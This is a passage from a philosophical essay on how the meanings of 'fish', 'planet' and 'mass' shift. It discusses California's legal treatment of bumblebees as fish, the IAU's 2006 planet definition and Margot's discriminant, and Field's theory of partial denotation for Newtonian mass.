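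Three conservation groups petitioned the commission in 2018 to list four species of bumblebee as endangered. In June 2019 it made them candidates, meaning species under formal review for listing. Eight agricultural organisations and companies sued, and the trial court agreed with them that "invertebrate" in section 45 meant animals connected to a marine habitat. On appeal they made these arguments, among others:

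- If section 45 applied to the act, the word "amphibian" in the act would be redundant, since amphibians would already count as fish.
- A word in a list takes its meaning from its neighbours, so "invertebrate" should mean an aquatic one.
- The 1984 bill had named invertebrates separately until senators deleted the word, and a Senate committee wrote that the bill would exclude all of them.
- In 1998 the state's Attorney General had concluded that insects were ineligible.

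The judges admitted that the repeated "amphibian" created some tension in the text, but they treated the rule against redundancy as only a guide. They relied most on the land snail, which legislators had accepted as a threatened species in 1984 when they carried existing listings over into the new act. It could qualify only as a fish. Some crustaceans and amphibians also live on land, such as the pill bug and the Siskiyou Mountains salamander. The judges gave the Attorney General's opinion no weight because he hadn't mentioned section 45. They also had a duty to interpret conservation laws liberally. They concluded that "fish" in section 45 was a term of art, and that the commission could list any invertebrate that was sufficiently endangered.

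The snail is good evidence that a legal fish can live on land, but weaker evidence that a bee can be one, because a snail is a mollusk and section 45 lists mollusks separately from invertebrates. Someone could accept that land mollusks count and still think "invertebrate" meant only animals like sea urchins.

The judges' inference from the deleted word is weaker still. They thought legislators had deleted "invertebrate" because the state's wildlife department had told them that section 45 already covered invertebrates. In one passage they say the deletion came after the department's analysis of the bill, but by their own chronology senators deleted the word on 25 June 1984, the day before the department submitted its analysis. The legislators did have that analysis when they amended the bill again in August, and they did not change section 45.

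The ruling became final on 30 June 2022. From then on, nobody could take any of the four species without a permit, according to Perkins Coie's *California Court Rules Bees Can Be Listed Under California Endangered Species Act* (2022). In September the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye wrote that this decision neither endorsed nor rejected the appeal court's analysis, and that legislators could amend the law. Stanford Law School's *Native Bumblebees Become First Insects Protected Under the California Endangered Species Act* (2022) is an account by the clinic that represented the conservation groups.

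Depending on who is speaking, "fish" now has at least four different extensions:

| | Animal living in water | Gilled, cold-blooded vertebrate | Whole branch of jawed vertebrates | California's section 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild salmon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Whale | yes | no | yes | no |
| Starfish | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bumblebee | no | no | no | yes |
| Human being | no | no | yes | no |

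### Did science correct the ordinary word?

Dupré thinks scientists never discovered that whales are not fish, though most educated people would probably say they did. He once argued that whales are fish. He later gave this up because educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he thinks this settles the matter for a word of ordinary language. Nothing zoologists had found changed his mind, and he still holds that whales were fish until speakers changed the word for bad reasons.

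Dupré argues that neither "whale" nor "fish" is a scientific term. Dolphins and porpoises are closely related to the toothed whales, but people don't call them whales, mainly because they are too small. The animals people call fish are a similarly mixed group. "Mammal" is different, because ordinary speakers borrowed it from zoologists, who can therefore discover what all mammals have in common. The fact that whales are mammals shows that they are not fish only if no mammal can be a fish. Dupré sees no reason to assume this, and in his view parents could teach their children that whales are mammalian fish.

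He considers two defences of the change. The first is that telling children whales aren't fish teaches them something useful about whales, but the term "mammalian fish" would teach them as much. The second is moral: people feel worse about eating an intelligent animal if they don't think of it as a fish. This can't explain the change, because people stopped counting whales as fish long before many of them minded eating whales.

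Dupré and Carnap agree that zoologists were not correcting a factual mistake. They can both be right, because Carnap was defending the new concept for use in zoology, while Dupré objects to its spread into everyday speech. Dupré later returns, in *Disorder* (2025), to the wider view behind his objection, that people can classify the same things in many ways.

The New York verdict makes the question harder. Mark Sainsbury finds a paradox in it in his article "Fishy business" (2014). As Phillips, in *Cetacean semantics*, reports, Sainsbury thinks that resolving the paradox will take carefully formulated principles of metasemantics, the study of what gives words their meanings. Three claims show how a conflict can arise:

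1. The jury was right that whale oil was fish oil.
2. Whale oil is fish oil only if whales are fish.
3. Whales are not fish, and they were not fish in 1818.

Each claim sounds plausible, but they can't all be true if "fish" means the same thing in all of them. Dupré can say that the word's meaning has changed, so New Yorkers in 1818 spoke truly when they said "whales are fish", and people today speak truly when they deny it.

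Someone who applies Putnam's theory of "water" to animals might instead reject the first claim and say that "fish" always applied to whatever shared the underlying nature of the usual samples, so the jury made a mistake. But that nature is hard to identify. If it is common descent, whales are fish, because the usual samples include sharks and salmon, and the smallest branch containing both also contains whales. Requiring gills would exclude whales, but a defender of this view would then have to explain why gills count as the underlying nature and living in water does not.

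The second claim can also be doubted. "Fish oil" was a trade term, and a jury can decide what merchants mean by it without deciding what a fish is. This is the most limited of the three answers, and it fits the evidence Maurice's lawyers presented, but it leaves open whether scientists corrected the word "fish" itself.

In *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, Taylor (2019) argues that whether whales are fish is the wrong question, because "fish" is not a legitimate category for biologists or for ordinary people. He compares classifiers to a school photographer, who sorts children by height, and a school cook, who sorts them by diet. Neither way of sorting is the correct one, but Taylor still rejects a classification that fails at its job or does it worse than a rival.

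Both court cases give his second test some support. The term "fish liver oil" made it clearer to New York's inspectors what to inspect than "fish oil" had, and a Californian law that mentioned insects by name would have avoided several years of litigation. But in these cases "fish" failed as a legal term. An angler or a cook may still find the everyday word good enough, even if she would struggle to define it.

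### Purposes and predictions

In his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a modern visitor telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's word, the Hebrew *dag*, covers whales. His officials in charge of *dag* have boats and work on the coast, while those in charge of land animals do not, so it would be foolish to hand whaling to the second group just because whales have lungs and tiny hairs. Solomon can accept everything the visitor tells him about whales and still have a good reason to keep calling them *dag*.

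The example supports Carnap and Dupré because it shows that two people can agree on all the facts about an animal and classify it differently without either being mistaken. Some groupings still work better than others. If Solomon had put camels under the officials with the boats, his system would have worked badly, whatever he called them.

Zack M. Davis, who has written several replies to Alexander, focuses on this limit. He grants that ancient sailors had a legitimate reason to want one word for salmon, sharks and dolphins, but he argues that people also use categories to predict what they haven't observed. Someone notices a few features of an animal, puts it in a category, and expects it to have the other features its members usually have. A dolphin resembles a tuna in shape and fins because both swim fast, but it resembles other mammals in its lungs, warm blood, milk, skeleton and genes.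 For most questions about a dolphin's body, "mammal" therefore gives better predictions than "water animal".

In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote on Twitter that it took staggering feats of definition to believe that dolphins aren't fish. He argued that if words like "fish" should follow genealogy, then all mammals, including dolphins, are fish. Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*.

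Soares is right that descent alone can't justify excluding dolphins from a group that includes sharks and salmon, but usefulness for prediction can. Land vertebrates changed so much after their ancestors left the water that someone who knows only that an animal belongs to the whole branch can't tell whether it has gills, fins or feathers. Leaving out land vertebrates and their descendants makes the group incomplete as a family tree but more useful for guessing what an unfamiliar fish will be like.

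Alexander and Davis disagree less than they may appear to. People's purposes determine what they need to predict, and the facts determine how well a category helps them predict it. The category "water animal" is useful to sailors who want to know where an animal lives and whether they will need a boat to catch it, but not to an anatomist. Davis adds that a purpose can't make a category useful unless its members share the relevant features.

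California's definition supports a prediction about the law: the commission can protect any sea urchin, frog or bumblebee species that is sufficiently endangered. The definition might still look like a counterexample because these animals have so little in common. But only people who know about section 45 can make the prediction. A farmer with no water on his land who reads that the act covers "fish" will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it doesn't concern him.

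## Planet: rival successors that compete for one word

American courts defined "fish" only for particular laws, but in August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the professional association that names celestial objects, tried to define "planet" for astronomy. Its members voted for a definition that excluded Pluto. Twenty years later scientists still argue about the definition, largely because they want the word for two different concepts. One depends on how strongly a body dominates the region around its orbit, and the other on the body's shape and interior.

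### From wandering lights to Eris

The word "planet" comes from the Greek *planētēs*, "wanderer". Ancient observers applied it to the seven lights that moved against the fixed stars: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. After Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers stopped counting the Sun as a planet and began to count the Earth, although it was not one of the lights seen moving across the sky.

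The usual story adds that the Moon lost its place at the same time, because it goes round the Earth. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, reject this part. They spent five years reviewing what astronomers and planetary scientists had published since Copernicus, and reached these conclusions:

- Copernican astronomers counted moons as planets because they resembled the other planets physically. Astronomers went on teaching this until the 1920s.
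- In the early 1800s the general public adopted a different concept, in which planets were few and orderly and moons were not planets. Metzger and colleagues trace it to astrology and to the belief that the cosmos is arranged for a purpose.
- Between about 1910 and 1955 astronomers lost interest in planets and accepted the public's concept without much thought.
- From about 1960, as spacecraft missions produced detailed data, scientists again began to call moons planets in their papers.

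Published texts are good evidence of how astronomers used a word, but weaker evidence of why the public preferred another use. The team also had a stake in the answer, since one member, Alan Stern, led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto and opposed the 2006 decision. Still, if their reading of the literature is right, it undermines an appeal to tradition by the astronomer Mike Brown, whose team discovered Eris. He wrote in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn't a planet* (2026) that his opponents' definition goes against 500 years of common usage. On Metzger's account, the common usage is only about 200 years old and astronomers didn't share it for much of that time, though neither history shows how scientists should use the word now.

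Between discovering Uranus in 1781 and Neptune in 1846, astronomers found Ceres and several other asteroids, which they at first counted as planets. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) write in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* that Ceres lost its status as a planet once astronomers found that it belonged to a belt of small bodies, and that Pluto later lost its status in the same way. Metzger and colleagues, citing their own 2019 study, claim that asteroids still counted as planets in 1930. If so, discovering the belt can't have been enough to reclassify Ceres, since by 1930 astronomers had known about its many neighbours for decades.

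Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, and textbooks then listed nine planets. From the 1990s, astronomers found many more icy bodies near Pluto, in a region called the Kuiper Belt. In 2005 Brown's team found Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto but about 25% more massive, as National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) recounts. Anyone who counted Pluto as a planet now had a good reason to count Eris too.

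### The vote in Prague

The immediate problem was what to call the new body, Eris. Ron Ekers, then president of the IAU, later explained that planets and small bodies had different naming conventions, so nobody could name Eris until the IAU had decided which it was. Metzger and colleagues consider this a grave error, because the IAU could have changed its naming procedure and left the classification open. They point out that zoologists designed their naming rules to leave questions of classification open.

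A working group of specialists had already tried to define "planet" and failed. *The IAU Resolutions on Planet Definition* (Perek, 2006) says the group's members agreed about the science but not about social and cultural issues such as the status of Pluto. The IAU then appointed a committee of seven, chaired by a historian of astronomy and including a popular science writer, and asked it to balance scientific facts with the need for social acceptance.

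Astronomers debated several drafts at the IAU's General Assembly in Prague, and some of these would have raised the number of planets to as many as 14, according to Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*. Under the final text, Resolution 5A, a planet is a celestial body that:

1. is in orbit around the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to overcome the stiffness of its material and pull it into a nearly round shape, and
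3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

A "dwarf planet" meets the first two conditions but not the third, and is not a satellite. Everything else that orbits the Sun, apart from satellites, is a "small Solar System body". Pluto fails the third condition because it shares its region with the rest of the Kuiper Belt.

Members voted on four resolutions on 24 August, and the IAU (2006) announced these results:

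| Resolution | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | Define planets, dwarf planets and small bodies | Passed by a great majority, without a count |
| 5B | Call the eight planets "classical" planets | Rejected, with 91 in favour and many more against |
| 6A | Make Pluto a dwarf planet and the prototype of a new category | Passed by 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions |
| 6B | Call that category "plutonian objects" | Rejected by 186 to 183 |

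Perek reports 30 abstentions on Resolution 6A, which brings the total to 424, the number of voting members given in *IAU Planet Definition* (2008). About 2,400 people had attended the assembly, and the IAU had about 9,000 members, but only those in the hall could vote.

Resolution 5B would have added only the word "classical" to the definition, according to the text the IAU (2006) published before the vote. Mercury through Neptune would have become "classical planets" and Pluto a "dwarf planet", so "planet" alone could have covered both, as "jade" covers two minerals. By rejecting 5B, the members gave the unqualified word to only one successor. The resulting terminology is odd, because a dwarf planet in the IAU's usage is not a planet, even though a dwarf star is a star.

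Critics object to the procedure as well as the outcome. The IAU's bye-laws require members to submit scientific motions six months in advance, but Metzger and colleagues say its leaders set this rule aside and told the committee to keep its discussions secret. They argue that scientists should never settle a classification by vote, because useful categories develop along with the theories that use them. Margot and colleagues defend a definition much like the IAU's but blame the bad publicity on the rush to revise a flawed draft within two weeks.

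### The dynamical concept and Margot's test

The third condition expresses the dynamical concept of a planet. Taken literally, it would exclude everything, since gravity constantly nudges asteroids and comets into the paths of the planets. In *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015), Jean-Luc Margot therefore tests whether a body could clear its zone in the time available, whether or not it has done so. He builds the test in four steps:

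1. **Choose a zone.** The Hill radius is roughly the distance within which a body's own gravity, rather than its star's, controls smaller objects nearby. Margot's zone extends 2√3 Hill radii, or about three and a half, which is the region where a growing planet collects its material.
2. **Estimate how long it takes to clear.** Each time a small object passes the body, gravity gives it a kick that randomly raises or lowers its orbital energy. The kicks accumulate like the steps of a random walk, so an object that needs twice the energy change to leave the zone takes about four times as long.
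3. **Set a time limit.** For the Solar System Margot uses 10 billion years, about as long as the Sun will burn hydrogen in its core.
4. **Find the smallest mass that clears the zone in time.** For bodies that orbit the Sun this is 0.00124 × a^(9/8) Earth masses, where a is the average size of the orbit in astronomical units (au). One au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Margot's discriminant, written Π, is the body's mass divided by this minimum. If m is the mass in Earth masses, then:

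Π = 807 × m ÷ a^(9/8)

A body with a Π of at least 1 can clear its zone. For the Earth, m and a are both 1, so Π is 807. Pluto has a mass of 0.0022 Earth masses and orbits at about 39.5 au, and 39.5^(9/8) is about 62.5. Its Π is therefore 807 × 0.0022 ÷ 62.5, or about 0.028, so it has less than 3% of the mass it would need. Pluto is about 14 times as massive as Ceres, but Ceres has a slightly higher Π, 0.040, because a body closer to the Sun needs less mass to clear its zone.

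Mars scores 54, the lowest of the eight planets but more than a thousand times Ceres's score. Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, used other measures of dominance and found even wider gaps. Margot could raise or lower his threshold considerably without changing the list of planets. His test is also much more exact, in Carnap's sense, than "has cleared the neighbourhood".

Metzger complains that the result depends mainly on a body's distance from the Sun. Aktuálně.cz's *V Praze ho vyškrtli ze seznamu planet* reports his example that the Earth would fail to clear its orbit if it were as far away as Pluto. This is wrong by Margot's formula, under which the Earth would score about 13 there and pass. But Mercury would score only about 0.7 and fail, and Margot accepts that even an Earth-mass body would not be a planet at 400 au. Margot replies that people often classify things by location. Magma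 becomes lava when it reaches the surface, and an asteroid becomes a meteorite when it lands. These examples show that classifying by location can be useful, but they don't show that it is useful for planets.

In their later paper, Margot and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which sorts data without labelled examples, to look for natural groups among the 18 most massive bodies that orbit the Sun. Using the bodies' Π values, it separated the eight planets from the rest. An algorithm can group bodies only by the features that researchers give it, although Margot and colleagues call the analysis dispassionate. When they used mass alone, two groups fitted the data about as well as three, and the three-group version separated the giant planets from the rocky ones. The analysis is good evidence of a real gap in dominance, but weaker evidence that the word "planet" should follow that gap.

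### The geophysical concept

Under the geophysical concept, a planet is any body massive enough for its own gravity to make it round but not massive enough to fuse elements, as stars do. It doesn't matter what the body orbits, or whether it orbits anything. Metzger and colleagues defend this concept because they think it identifies the bodies with complex geology.

The concepts classify some important cases as follows:

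| | IAU definition (2006) | Dynamical concept | Geophysical concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | planet | planet (Π = 807) | planet |
| Pluto | dwarf planet | not a planet (Π = 0.028) | planet |
| Ceres | dwarf planet | not a planet (Π = 0.040) | planet |
| The Moon | satellite | not a planet, because it orbits the Earth | planet |
| Earth-mass body drifting between the stars | not covered | not a planet, because it orbits no star | planet |

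The geophysical concept would make the list much longer. Brown quotes one count that adds an asteroid, 17 moons of the outer planets and 10 to 200 Kuiper Belt objects. With the Moon and the present eight planets, the total is between 37 and 227.

Deciding which bodies are round enough is also difficult. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) notes that scientists have no agreed standard. Margot and colleagues add that they find no clear gap between round and irregular bodies, and that bodies in the transition differ in mass by a factor of about a hundred. Observers have measured the changing brightness of Neptune's moon Nereid some 600 times over 20 years and still can't tell whether it is nearly round. Nobody can expect to measure the shapes of planets around other stars in the foreseeable future.

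The IAU's definition has the same weakness, since it also requires roundness. Some planetary scientists have argued that Mercury and Venus fail this requirement, because their shapes may be slightly out of balance with their gravity. Margot would drop roundness, since nearly everything that can clear its zone is probably round. Supporters of the geophysical concept can't drop it, but they can reply that a category may be useful without a sharp edge, as "mountain" is.

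### What each concept is good for

A body that dominates its orbit has swept up or scattered most of the material around it. Margot and colleagues say this partly explains Earth's later history, because Earth gathered enough mass to hold an atmosphere and oceans and generate a magnetic field, while smaller bodies that formed nearby did not. The dynamical concept is therefore useful for studying how planetary systems form. It is also practical to apply, because astronomers can usually estimate a new planet's mass and orbit soon after discovering it.

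Margot and colleagues calculated Π for 5,443 planets around other stars, and all of them passed, the lowest scoring about 85. This supports their claim that the concept applies beyond the Solar System, but a test they all pass doesn't yet help sort them. Margot had acknowledged in 2015 that the pattern might only reflect which planets telescopes can detect.

The geophysical concept suits people who study surfaces and interiors. When New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015, it photographed mountains and nitrogen-ice glaciers, which a geologist can compare with features on other worlds regardless of what those worlds orbit. Russell (2013) develops a system for such comparisons in *Geophysical Classification of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Moons*. His composition codes group the Moon and Jupiter's moon Io with Earth, Venus and Mars as mostly silicate rock. Pluto and Ceres go with the large moons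 Ganymede and Titan, which are also mostly rock but contain a good deal of ice.

Russell calls planets, dwarf planets and round moons collectively "planetary bodies". A geologist can use this term for the geophysical concept and reserve the unqualified word "planet" for the dynamical one. For many purposes she can also set aside the question "Is Pluto a planet?" and report that Pluto is round and doesn't dominate its orbit.

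Margot and colleagues strongly oppose calling moons planets, because they think it hides an important fact about them. Io, for example, has volcanoes only because it orbits Jupiter rather than the Sun. This is a good reason to record what a body orbits, but not a decisive reason to deny that Io is a planet. Astronomers who spoke of "primary" and "secondary" planets recorded the same fact and still called both kinds planets.

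Both camps have compared the dispute to the one over whether whales are fish. Metzger and colleagues want scientists to replace the public's concept of a planet, as zoologists replaced the old concept of a fish. On the other side, Wong (2026) argues in *Pluto isn't a planet for the same reason whales aren't fish* that history helps mark out natural categories. The comparison doesn't help either camp much. Zoologists agreed on a replacement before the public adopted it, whereas planetary scientists and astronomers haven't agreed on one. And descent alone, as noted earlier, can't justify excluding whales from the fish.

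Many people also want a short list of planets to teach children. Metzger and colleagues report that many astronomers argued for such a list in 2006 because they believed the public expected only a few planets. This purpose counts against the geophysical concept, but it doesn't single out the dynamical one, since the traditional nine planets would have served teachers equally well. Margot and colleagues also propose a simpler definition, under which a planet must orbit a star or similar body and have a mass between 10²³ kilograms and 13 times that of Jupiter. In the Solar System, this gives the same eight planets as the dynamical concept without any calculation about orbits.

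The function rule is hard to apply here. The word's original function was to distinguish moving lights in the sky from fixed ones. Neither successor does this, since both exclude the Sun and include Neptune, which is invisible to the naked eye. If a later function is the relevant one, someone has to choose among explaining how planetary systems form, comparing worlds and teaching children, and no single successor is best for all three.

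### The dispute in 2026

On 28 April 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a US Senate committee that he was "very much in the camp" of people who want to make Pluto a planet again. NDTV's *Why Pluto Lost Planet Status As NASA Chief Urges Reconsideration* reports that he said NASA was working on scientific papers and hoped to take its position to the wider scientific community. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas had raised the subject, and Libero's *Plutone tornerà ad essere un pianeta?* suggests he did so mainly because Tombaugh came from his state. That may explain why some Americans care about the label, but it doesn't affect which concept is more useful to scientists.

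Brown replied on 24 August, the twentieth anniversary of the vote. His argument runs as follows:

1. The main case for Pluto is that it looks and behaves like a planet, since it is round and has had volcanoes.
2. The Moon is also round and has had volcanoes, and it is 50% larger than Pluto.
3. The Moon is obviously not a planet.
4. So looks and behaviour aren't enough, and a body's orbit matters too.
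5. Pluto orbits within a swarm of similar bodies, so it isn't a planet either.

Metzger and colleagues would reject the third step, since they hold that moons are planets. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne, whom Cooper interviewed for the anniversary, also accepts a longer list of planets, which includes Pluto, Ceres, Eris, Makemake and Haumea. He thinks the IAU's decision harmed the public's perception of these worlds.

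The last step is doubtful even for someone who agrees about the Moon. That person could define a planet as any round body that orbits the Sun directly, which excludes the Moon but includes Pluto and the IAU's other dwarf planets, for a total of at least 13. Brown's argument works best against people who want the old list of nine back, because no general rule about shape or orbit is likely to admit Pluto and leave out Eris. *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't* (Pearson, 2026) reports that this makes many astronomers reluctant to reinstate Pluto.

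The IAU had taken no position on NASA's plans when Libero reported on them, and the 2006 definition remained in force. IAU officers had shown little enthusiasm for an earlier proposal to revise it, which Margot and Gladman submitted in the winter of 2023–24. The proposal would have added numerical criteria and extended the definition to planets around other stars. UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution* reproduces some of the correspondence. Maria Antonietta Barucci, president of the IAU division responsible for planetary systems, refused to bring the proposal to the 2024 assembly in that form and asked for discussion and consensus first. The next assembly is in 2027.

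The IAU could settle its own usage by a vote, which is all its resolution covers, and it had great influence over textbooks. But it could not make planetary scientists stop calling round moons planets in their papers, and Metzger and colleagues say many still do. They also cite Lisa Messeri's argument that the vagueness of "planet" was helpful before 2006 because it let different groups of researchers discuss their work without first agreeing on a definition. Owen Gingerich, who chaired the committee that drafted the original proposal, wrote a year later that trying to define the word at all had been a mistake.

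### Planets around other stars

Exoplanets, the planets of other stars, make it harder to keep the definition unchanged. Astronomers have found roughly 6,000, and the 2006 definition excludes them all because it requires a planet to orbit the Sun. In 2018 an IAU commission issued a separate working definition for exoplanets. An exoplanet must orbit a star, a stellar remnant or a brown dwarf, which is a body heavier than a planet but too light to become a star. Its mass must be less than 13 times Jupiter's and less than about one twenty-fifth that of the body it orbits.

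The commission based the lower limit for exoplanets on the Solar System definition, which requires a planet to be massive enough to become round and to clear its neighbourhood. But that 2006 definition gives no figure for either requirement, as Margot and colleagues point out, so the exoplanet limit is undefined too.

Some discoveries, such as rogue planets, fit neither definition well. Rogue planets formed around a star and later escaped from it, and the IAU's working group on exoplanets says they are not planets. Under the dynamical concept, such a world stops being a planet when it leaves its star, even if its surface and interior have not changed.

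In July 2026 astronomers reported that a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter orbits a brown dwarf every 171 days, while the brown dwarf takes about 5,000 years to orbit the star CD-35 2722. National Geographic reports that the astronomers didn't know whether to call this world a moon, a planet or something else. Margot's 2015 definition excludes anything that orbits a brown dwarf, so this world would not count as a planet. The simpler definition he proposed with Gladman and Yang in 2024 allows a planet to orbit a brown dwarf, so this world would count as a planet if its mass is within the definition's limits.

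## Mass: what a word referred to before it split

Astronomers and planetary scientists still disagree about which bodies to call planets. Physicists have largely agreed on what to call mass, but philosophers dispute what the word referred to before Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905. If the word referred to no single quantity, it is hard to say which of Newton's statements about mass were true.

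### One quantity in Newton, two in relativity

In Newtonian physics, force equals mass times acceleration, momentum equals mass times velocity, and kinetic energy equals half the mass times the square of the velocity. The same value for a body's mass works in all three formulas. Watkins, in *The Ambiguity of Relativistic Mass*, gives this as the reason physicists took mass to be an intrinsic property. They also assumed that all observers would agree on a body's mass, however fast it moved relative to them.

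In relativity no single quantity does all of this. A body's rest mass, m, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is γm, where γ (gamma) depends on the body's speed v relative to the observer and on the speed of light c:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Momentum equals relativistic mass times velocity, or γmv, where m is rest mass and γ depends on speed. Observers who see the same body moving at different speeds therefore agree on its rest mass but not its relativistic mass.

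Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6c. Then γ is 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25. Its relativistic mass is 1.25 kg, so the body has 25% more momentum than Newton's formula gives if "mass" means rest mass.

At 30 km/s, roughly the speed of the Earth in its orbit, v²/c² is one hundred-millionth. At such low speeds γ exceeds 1 by about half of v²/c², or 5 parts in a billion, so the rest mass and relativistic mass of a 1 kg body differ by 5 micrograms. Nobody in Newton's time could have measured that difference, so physicists didn't need to choose between the two. Stuart Armstrong, who studies how an AI system's goals can split in new situations, also uses rest mass as an example.

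The other Newtonian formulas also give conflicting values for the mass. At 0.6c, the 1 kg body resists a sideways push as a 1.25 kg Newtonian body would, but it resists a push along its direction of motion as a 1.95 kg Newtonian body would (γ³ times the rest mass). Its kinetic energy equals that of a Newtonian body of about 1.39 kg moving at the same speed.

In *The concept of mass (mass, energy, relativity)* (1989), the particle physicist Lev Okun compares the roles of mass in the two theories. The table below draws on his comparison. Relativistic mass equals a body's total energy divided by c², and its entries in the table follow from this.

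| Newtonian principle | True of rest mass? | True of relativistic mass? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass is the same for all observers | yes | no |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | no | yes |
| Force is mass times acceleration | no | only for a force at right angles to the motion |
| The mass of a group of free particles is the sum of their masses | no | yes |
| The mass of an isolated system stays constant | yes | yes |
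| Mass measures the amount of matter | no | no |
| Mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body | no | no |

The last two rows may be surprising. Heating a piece of iron to 200 °C increases its rest mass by about one part in a trillion, and making it move faster increases its relativistic mass, but neither adds any atoms. The Earth's gravity pulls twice as hard on a particle of light moving horizontally as on one of the same energy falling vertically.

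### Did Einstein change the subject?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that Newton's "mass" and Einstein's "mass" refer to different things. He wrote that Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Paul Feyerabend similarly thought that physicists had to abandon the classical concept completely once they adopted relativity. If Kuhn and Feyerabend are right, it is hard to see how Einstein could have corrected Newton, since he was talking about something else.

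Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that a word can keep its reference through a change of theory if no other suitable referent lies nearby. Jews, Christians and Muslims hold conflicting beliefs about Jerusalem, but they all refer to the same city because no other city comes close to fitting their descriptions. Norton treats mass the same way. At low speeds, Newton's and Einstein's theories assign the Moon the same mass, apart from tiny errors, and he thinks this is enough for "mass" to refer to the same property in both.

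This is a good answer to Kuhn, since a disagreement about whether mass is conserved doesn't show that Einstein was talking about something else. But Norton's argument works only if there is a single nearby candidate for what "mass" referred to, and here there are two, rest mass and relativistic mass. For an observer at rest relative to the Sun, the Moon's rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about 5 parts in a billion. Norton's principle doesn't determine which of them Newton was talking about.

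### Field's argument

The philosopher Hartry Field took up this problem in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Newton held that a body's mass is the same for all observers and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity.
2. Rest mass is the same for all observers, but momentum is not rest mass times velocity.
3. Momentum is relativistic mass times velocity, but relativistic mass is not the same for all observers.
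4. Nothing else in Newton's use of the word gives a good reason to prefer one quantity to the other.
5. So no fact makes his word refer to rest mass alone or to relativistic mass alone.
6. But the word did not fail to refer altogether, because Newtonians used it to say many true things, such as that the Sun has more mass than the Earth.
7. The word must therefore have had a weaker relation to both quantities.

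Field calls this relation partial denotation. A word partially denotes each of several things when nothing makes it refer to one of them alone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) places his view among less sweeping doubts about reference, because he claims only that some words sometimes lack a determinate referent.

Several attempts to avoid the fifth step fail. Putnam's theory that a word like "water" refers to whatever its samples have in common doesn't settle which mass Newton meant, because every body he could have used as a sample had both a rest mass and a relativistic mass. Okun concludes that the m in the relativistic formulas for momentum and kinetic energy is the ordinary Newtonian mass, because these formulas turn into Newton's at low speeds. But relativistic mass gives the same results at low speeds. Newton's own claims don't settle the question either.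 His claim that all observers agree on a body's mass is exactly true of rest mass and his momentum law is only approximately true of it, while the reverse holds for relativistic mass.

A newer proposal may leave the choice open too. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, argues that a term in physics refers to something only if scientists can specify it within the range where their theory is accurate. For Newtonian mechanics, that range is speeds far below that of light, where measurements barely distinguish the two quantities.

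### How partial denotation works

On Field's account, an admissible assignment treats "mass" as referring to just one of the things it partially denotes, and to the same one throughout a sentence. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on every admissible assignment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
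|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth. | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for all observers. | false | false | false |

The sentence about the Sun is true for any observer Newton could have had in mind. It would be false of relativistic mass only if the Earth moved past the observer at very nearly the speed of light while the Sun did not.

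In the last row, the whole sentence is false although neither half is. People normally expect a false "and" sentence to have a false part, but this result describes Newton's situation fairly well. Relativity showed that he could not be right about both principles, and nothing in his use of "mass" determined which one was wrong.

Field's rule also explains why Newtonian physics was so successful. An astronomer who said that a planet's momentum was equal to its mass times its velocity to within one part in a million said something true on both assignments. Most practical statements about mass were approximate in this way, so they were true or false in the ordinary sense, and only the exact general laws lack a truth value.

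But if rest mass is a candidate because it satisfies some of the Newtonian principles in the table, other quantities might be candidates too, such as the ratio of force to acceleration along the direction of motion. Field's rule can handle any number of candidates but provides no criterion for choosing them. This matters because the more candidates there are, the fewer Newtonian sentences are true on all of them.

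### The case for rest mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in "Against Indeterminacy" (1977), arguing that Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass. The momentum law is the main obstacle to this view, but the law can be made true of rest mass.

Velocity is distance divided by time, and in relativity the result depends on whose clock measures the time. The 1 kg body moves at 0.6c by the observer's clock, but a clock travelling with the body records only 0.8 seconds for each of the observer's seconds. If the observer divides the distance he measures by the time on the body's clock, he gets 0.6c ÷ 0.8, or 0.75c. Multiplying this by the rest mass of 1 kg gives the right momentum, the same as 1.25 kg times 0.6c. LibreTexts' *Momentum*, a chapter of a relativity textbook, derives the momentum formula this way, using a single m that is the same for all observers. Rest mass then satisfies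 both of Newton's principles, and the factor γ is part of the velocity.

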